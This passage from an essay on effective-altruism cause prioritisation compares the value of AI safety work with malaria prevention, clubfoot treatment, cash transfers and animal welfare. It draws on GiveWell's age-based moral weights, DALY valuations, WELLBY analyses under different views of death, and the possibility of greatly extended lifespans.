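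If the treatment is slow to arrive, the child is more likely than the average person to live long enough to get it. About 70% of people now alive will be alive in 30 years, compared with roughly 95% of today's toddlers. For a treatment that arrives then, the ratio approaches 74% however long the extension is. But poverty reduces the child's chance of getting the treatment. If children in malarial countries have half the average chance, the child's expected total in the main example drops from 199 years to 132, and AI safety again has 1.3 times the value per death.

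These adjustments move the ratio in both directions, and none of them is large compared with the uncertainty about cost.

### How funders weight deaths by age

Two funders that compare global health programmes by cost-effectiveness use neither deaths nor years in pure form. GiveWell (2025) compares programmes with "moral weights", in which doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1. Its weight for averting a death depends on age:

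| Age at death | Weight |
|---|---|
| Newborn | 84 |
| 1–4 | 127 |
| 5–9 | 134 |
| 40 | 86 |
| Over 80 | 12 |

From middle childhood onwards, the weights fall roughly in line with the years of life left. Among the youngest children, though, the weights rise with age, so a newborn has a much lower weight than a five-year-old despite having more years left.

GiveWell reached these numbers in stages. By early 2019 it had combined its employees' judgements into a weight of 48 for a child's death and 85 for an adult's. It then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who valued young children's lives much more highly than adults'. GiveWell moved both weights to 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages, and used their answers to replace the single weight of 100 with weights that vary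 by age.

Nobody designed these weights for AI risk. Applied to the whole world's population, the early weights average about 76 per person if "child" means anyone under 15, and the current ones average about 94.

| Way of counting | Young child | Average person | Average ÷ child |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, early 2019 | 48 | 76 | 1.6 |
| GiveWell, after the survey | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| GiveWell, current | 127 | 94 | 0.74 |
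| Ordinary remaining years | 65 | 40 | 0.62 |

In little more than a year, GiveWell changed its weights in a way that would have more than halved the value of AI safety relative to malaria prevention. This is a bigger shift than switching from counting deaths to counting ordinary life-years would produce. GiveWell describes its present approach as unsatisfactory and lacking a clear rationale, and plans to revisit it.

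Yet the last revision made little difference to the choices GiveWell faced. GiveWell calculated that its 2020 weights made three of its life-saving charities look only 4–13% more cost-effective relative to cash transfers. All three mainly helped children, so their average weight changed little.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, measures health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add years lost to early death and years of healthy life lost to illness. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* values each DALY at about $100,000, with a dollar defined by its worth to someone earning $50,000 a year. As Open Philanthropy, it decided to convert deaths into DALYs in line with GiveWell's age weights, which gave about 51 DALYs for a young child's death from malaria and 32 for an adult's. Kenya's life table would have given 68 for the child, and the Global Burden of Disease reference table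 more than 84.

The two funders still differ over how to weigh health against income. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that the funder gives health effects 25% more weight relative to income effects than GiveWell does.

### Views of death and the value of a bednet

The Happier Lives Institute, which ranks charities by how much happier they make people, has studied how far such comparisons depend on philosophy. *The elephant in the bednet* (Plant, McGuire and Dupret, 2022) compares three charities: the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bednets; StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression; and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. It measures their benefits in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one extra point on a 0–10 scale of life satisfaction for one year.

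The value of a bednet depends partly on the neutral point, the level of satisfaction at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If a child would grow up to rate her life at 4, each year saved is worth 4 WELLBYs with a neutral point of 0 but only 2 with a neutral point of 2. The neutral point doesn't affect the value of therapy or cash, because raising someone from 4 to 5 is a gain of one point wherever the neutral point lies.

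The other choice is which view of death to use. Under deprivationism, the study's name for the deprivation account, the loss is the child's wellbeing level multiplied by the years she loses. To apply McMahan's time-relative interest account, Plant and colleagues model a child's ties to her future self as growing steadily from before birth until they reach full strength at some age. For a five-year-old with 65 years ahead of her, the loss counts as 65 years if that age is 5, 21 if it is 15 and 12 if it is 25. On the Epicurean view she loses nothing, so a net is worth only what it does for people who would have lived anyway.

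With a neutral point of 0, $1,000 spent on nets produced about 90 WELLBYs under deprivationism, 56 or 41 under two versions of the time-relative interest account, and 6 under the Epicurean view. The same amount produced about 77 WELLBYs through therapy and about 9 through cash under every view. Nets produced more WELLBYs than therapy only under deprivationism, and only if the neutral point was below 1.

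The figure for therapy has since fallen. Happier Lives Institute's *Charity evaluations* now gives StrongMinds about 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 and GiveDirectly 7.6. If the 2022 figures for nets still held, nets would be at least level with therapy on both versions of McMahan's account at a neutral point of 0. The ranking therefore depends as much on evidence about therapy as on the philosophy of death. The study's more lasting result is that its estimates for a single charity varied fifteenfold, even though the charity's effects on mortality were never in dispute.

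The time-relative interest account has an even larger effect on the comparison with AI risk, since most victims of an AI catastrophe would be adults. If ties reach full strength at 25, applying the same reduction to each age group in the world table leaves the average person with roughly 31 years to lose, against 12 for the five-year-old. Averting a death through AI safety then counts for about 2.6 times as much as saving the five-year-old, compared with 0.62 times as much under a plain count of ordinary years.

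Adding extended years no longer brings the ratio back towards one, because the child's weak ties to her future reduce the weight of those years too. With a 10% chance of 1,400 years, she loses about 37 weighted years and the average person about 140, a ratio of 3.8. The rule that long extensions restore the ranking by deaths therefore assumes that a given future is worth as much to a small child as to an adult, which people who accept McMahan's account deny.

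### Causes that improve lives without lengthening them

Counting extended years changes rankings most when only one of the options saves lives. GiveWell estimates that $10,000 might double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot for eight children, or prevent two deaths from malaria. On GiveWell's weights, the doubled consumption is worth 15 units. Correcting clubfoot is worth 240, at 30 for each lifetime of clubfoot averted, which almost ties with the 254 for preventing the malaria deaths.

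A 10% chance of a 1,400-year life would add about 134 expected years to each child saved. GiveWell values a year of healthy life at 2.3 units, so her weight would rise from 127 to about 434:

| Use of $10,000 | Ordinary years | With extended years |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 15 | 15 |
| Clubfoot treatment | 240 | 240 |
| Malaria prevention | 254 | 868 |

The clubfoot figure doesn't rise, because medicine that could stop ageing could presumably also correct clubfoot. The near tie therefore becomes a lead of more than three to one over clubfoot treatment. By comparison, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell differ by only 25% in how they weigh health against income.

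The choice of count can also change how AI safety ranks against other causes. Suppose a pain-relief programme provides the equivalent of a healthy year for $5. It beats AI safety if AI safety costs $9 per ordinary life-year, but loses if counting extended years lowers that cost to $2. This reversal depends on disputed adjustments to the value of a long life. If all years count equally, a 10% chance of 1,400 years multiplies the value of preventing a catastrophe by 4.4. The multiple falls to about 2.3 with Bostrom's middle setting for how quickly extra years lose value, and to less than 1.1 with a 3% discount rate. These disputes matter to a donor choosing between AI safety and pain relief, though one choosing between AI safety and malaria prevention can mostly ignore them.

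Counting extended years also creates a problem for a funder with a fixed standard. Coefficient Giving aims for roughly one year of healthy life for every $50 it spends. On ordinary years alone, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of universal death would meet that standard at any cost up to about $16 billion. Including the 10% chance of extended life would raise the limit to about $72 billion. But the $50 standard reflects what the funder's other grants achieve, and many of those save lives. If the funder counted extended years for those grants too, they would also produce more years per dollar, and the standard would have to become stricter. Keeping the old standard for AI safety would count the extended years for that cause but not for the others.

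Some people would put saving lives above raising incomes however many years were at stake. In 2025 IDinsight tested new versions of its survey for GiveWell. Its report, *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, found that about a quarter of the people questioned in Kenya said no number of extra cash recipients would persuade them to choose cash over saving one more child's life. IDinsight can't tell how many held a firm moral conviction and how many refused to make the comparison. Counting extended years can't change the order for those with the conviction, because they already rank cash last.

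Animal welfare raises the same issue as pain relief. Giving hens more space improves their lives without adding centuries to anyone's life, so a person who valued this and AI safety equally when counting only ordinary years would favour AI safety by 4.4 to 1 with extended years included. Rethink Priorities, a research group, has built a tool that lets users set separate weights for human deaths at various ages, human disability, doubled consumption and the welfare of farmed animals. A user who believes in extended years would raise the weights on human deaths and leave the others unchanged.

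For animals, though, the rule about who counts may matter more than the number of years lost. Chickens raised for meat live for weeks and laying hens rarely live much beyond two years, so most of the birds a welfare campaign would help have not hatched when the donor pays for it. A near-termist who leaves out unborn people and applies the same rule to chickens would have to exclude most of the campaign's benefit, even if she gave no weight to life extension.
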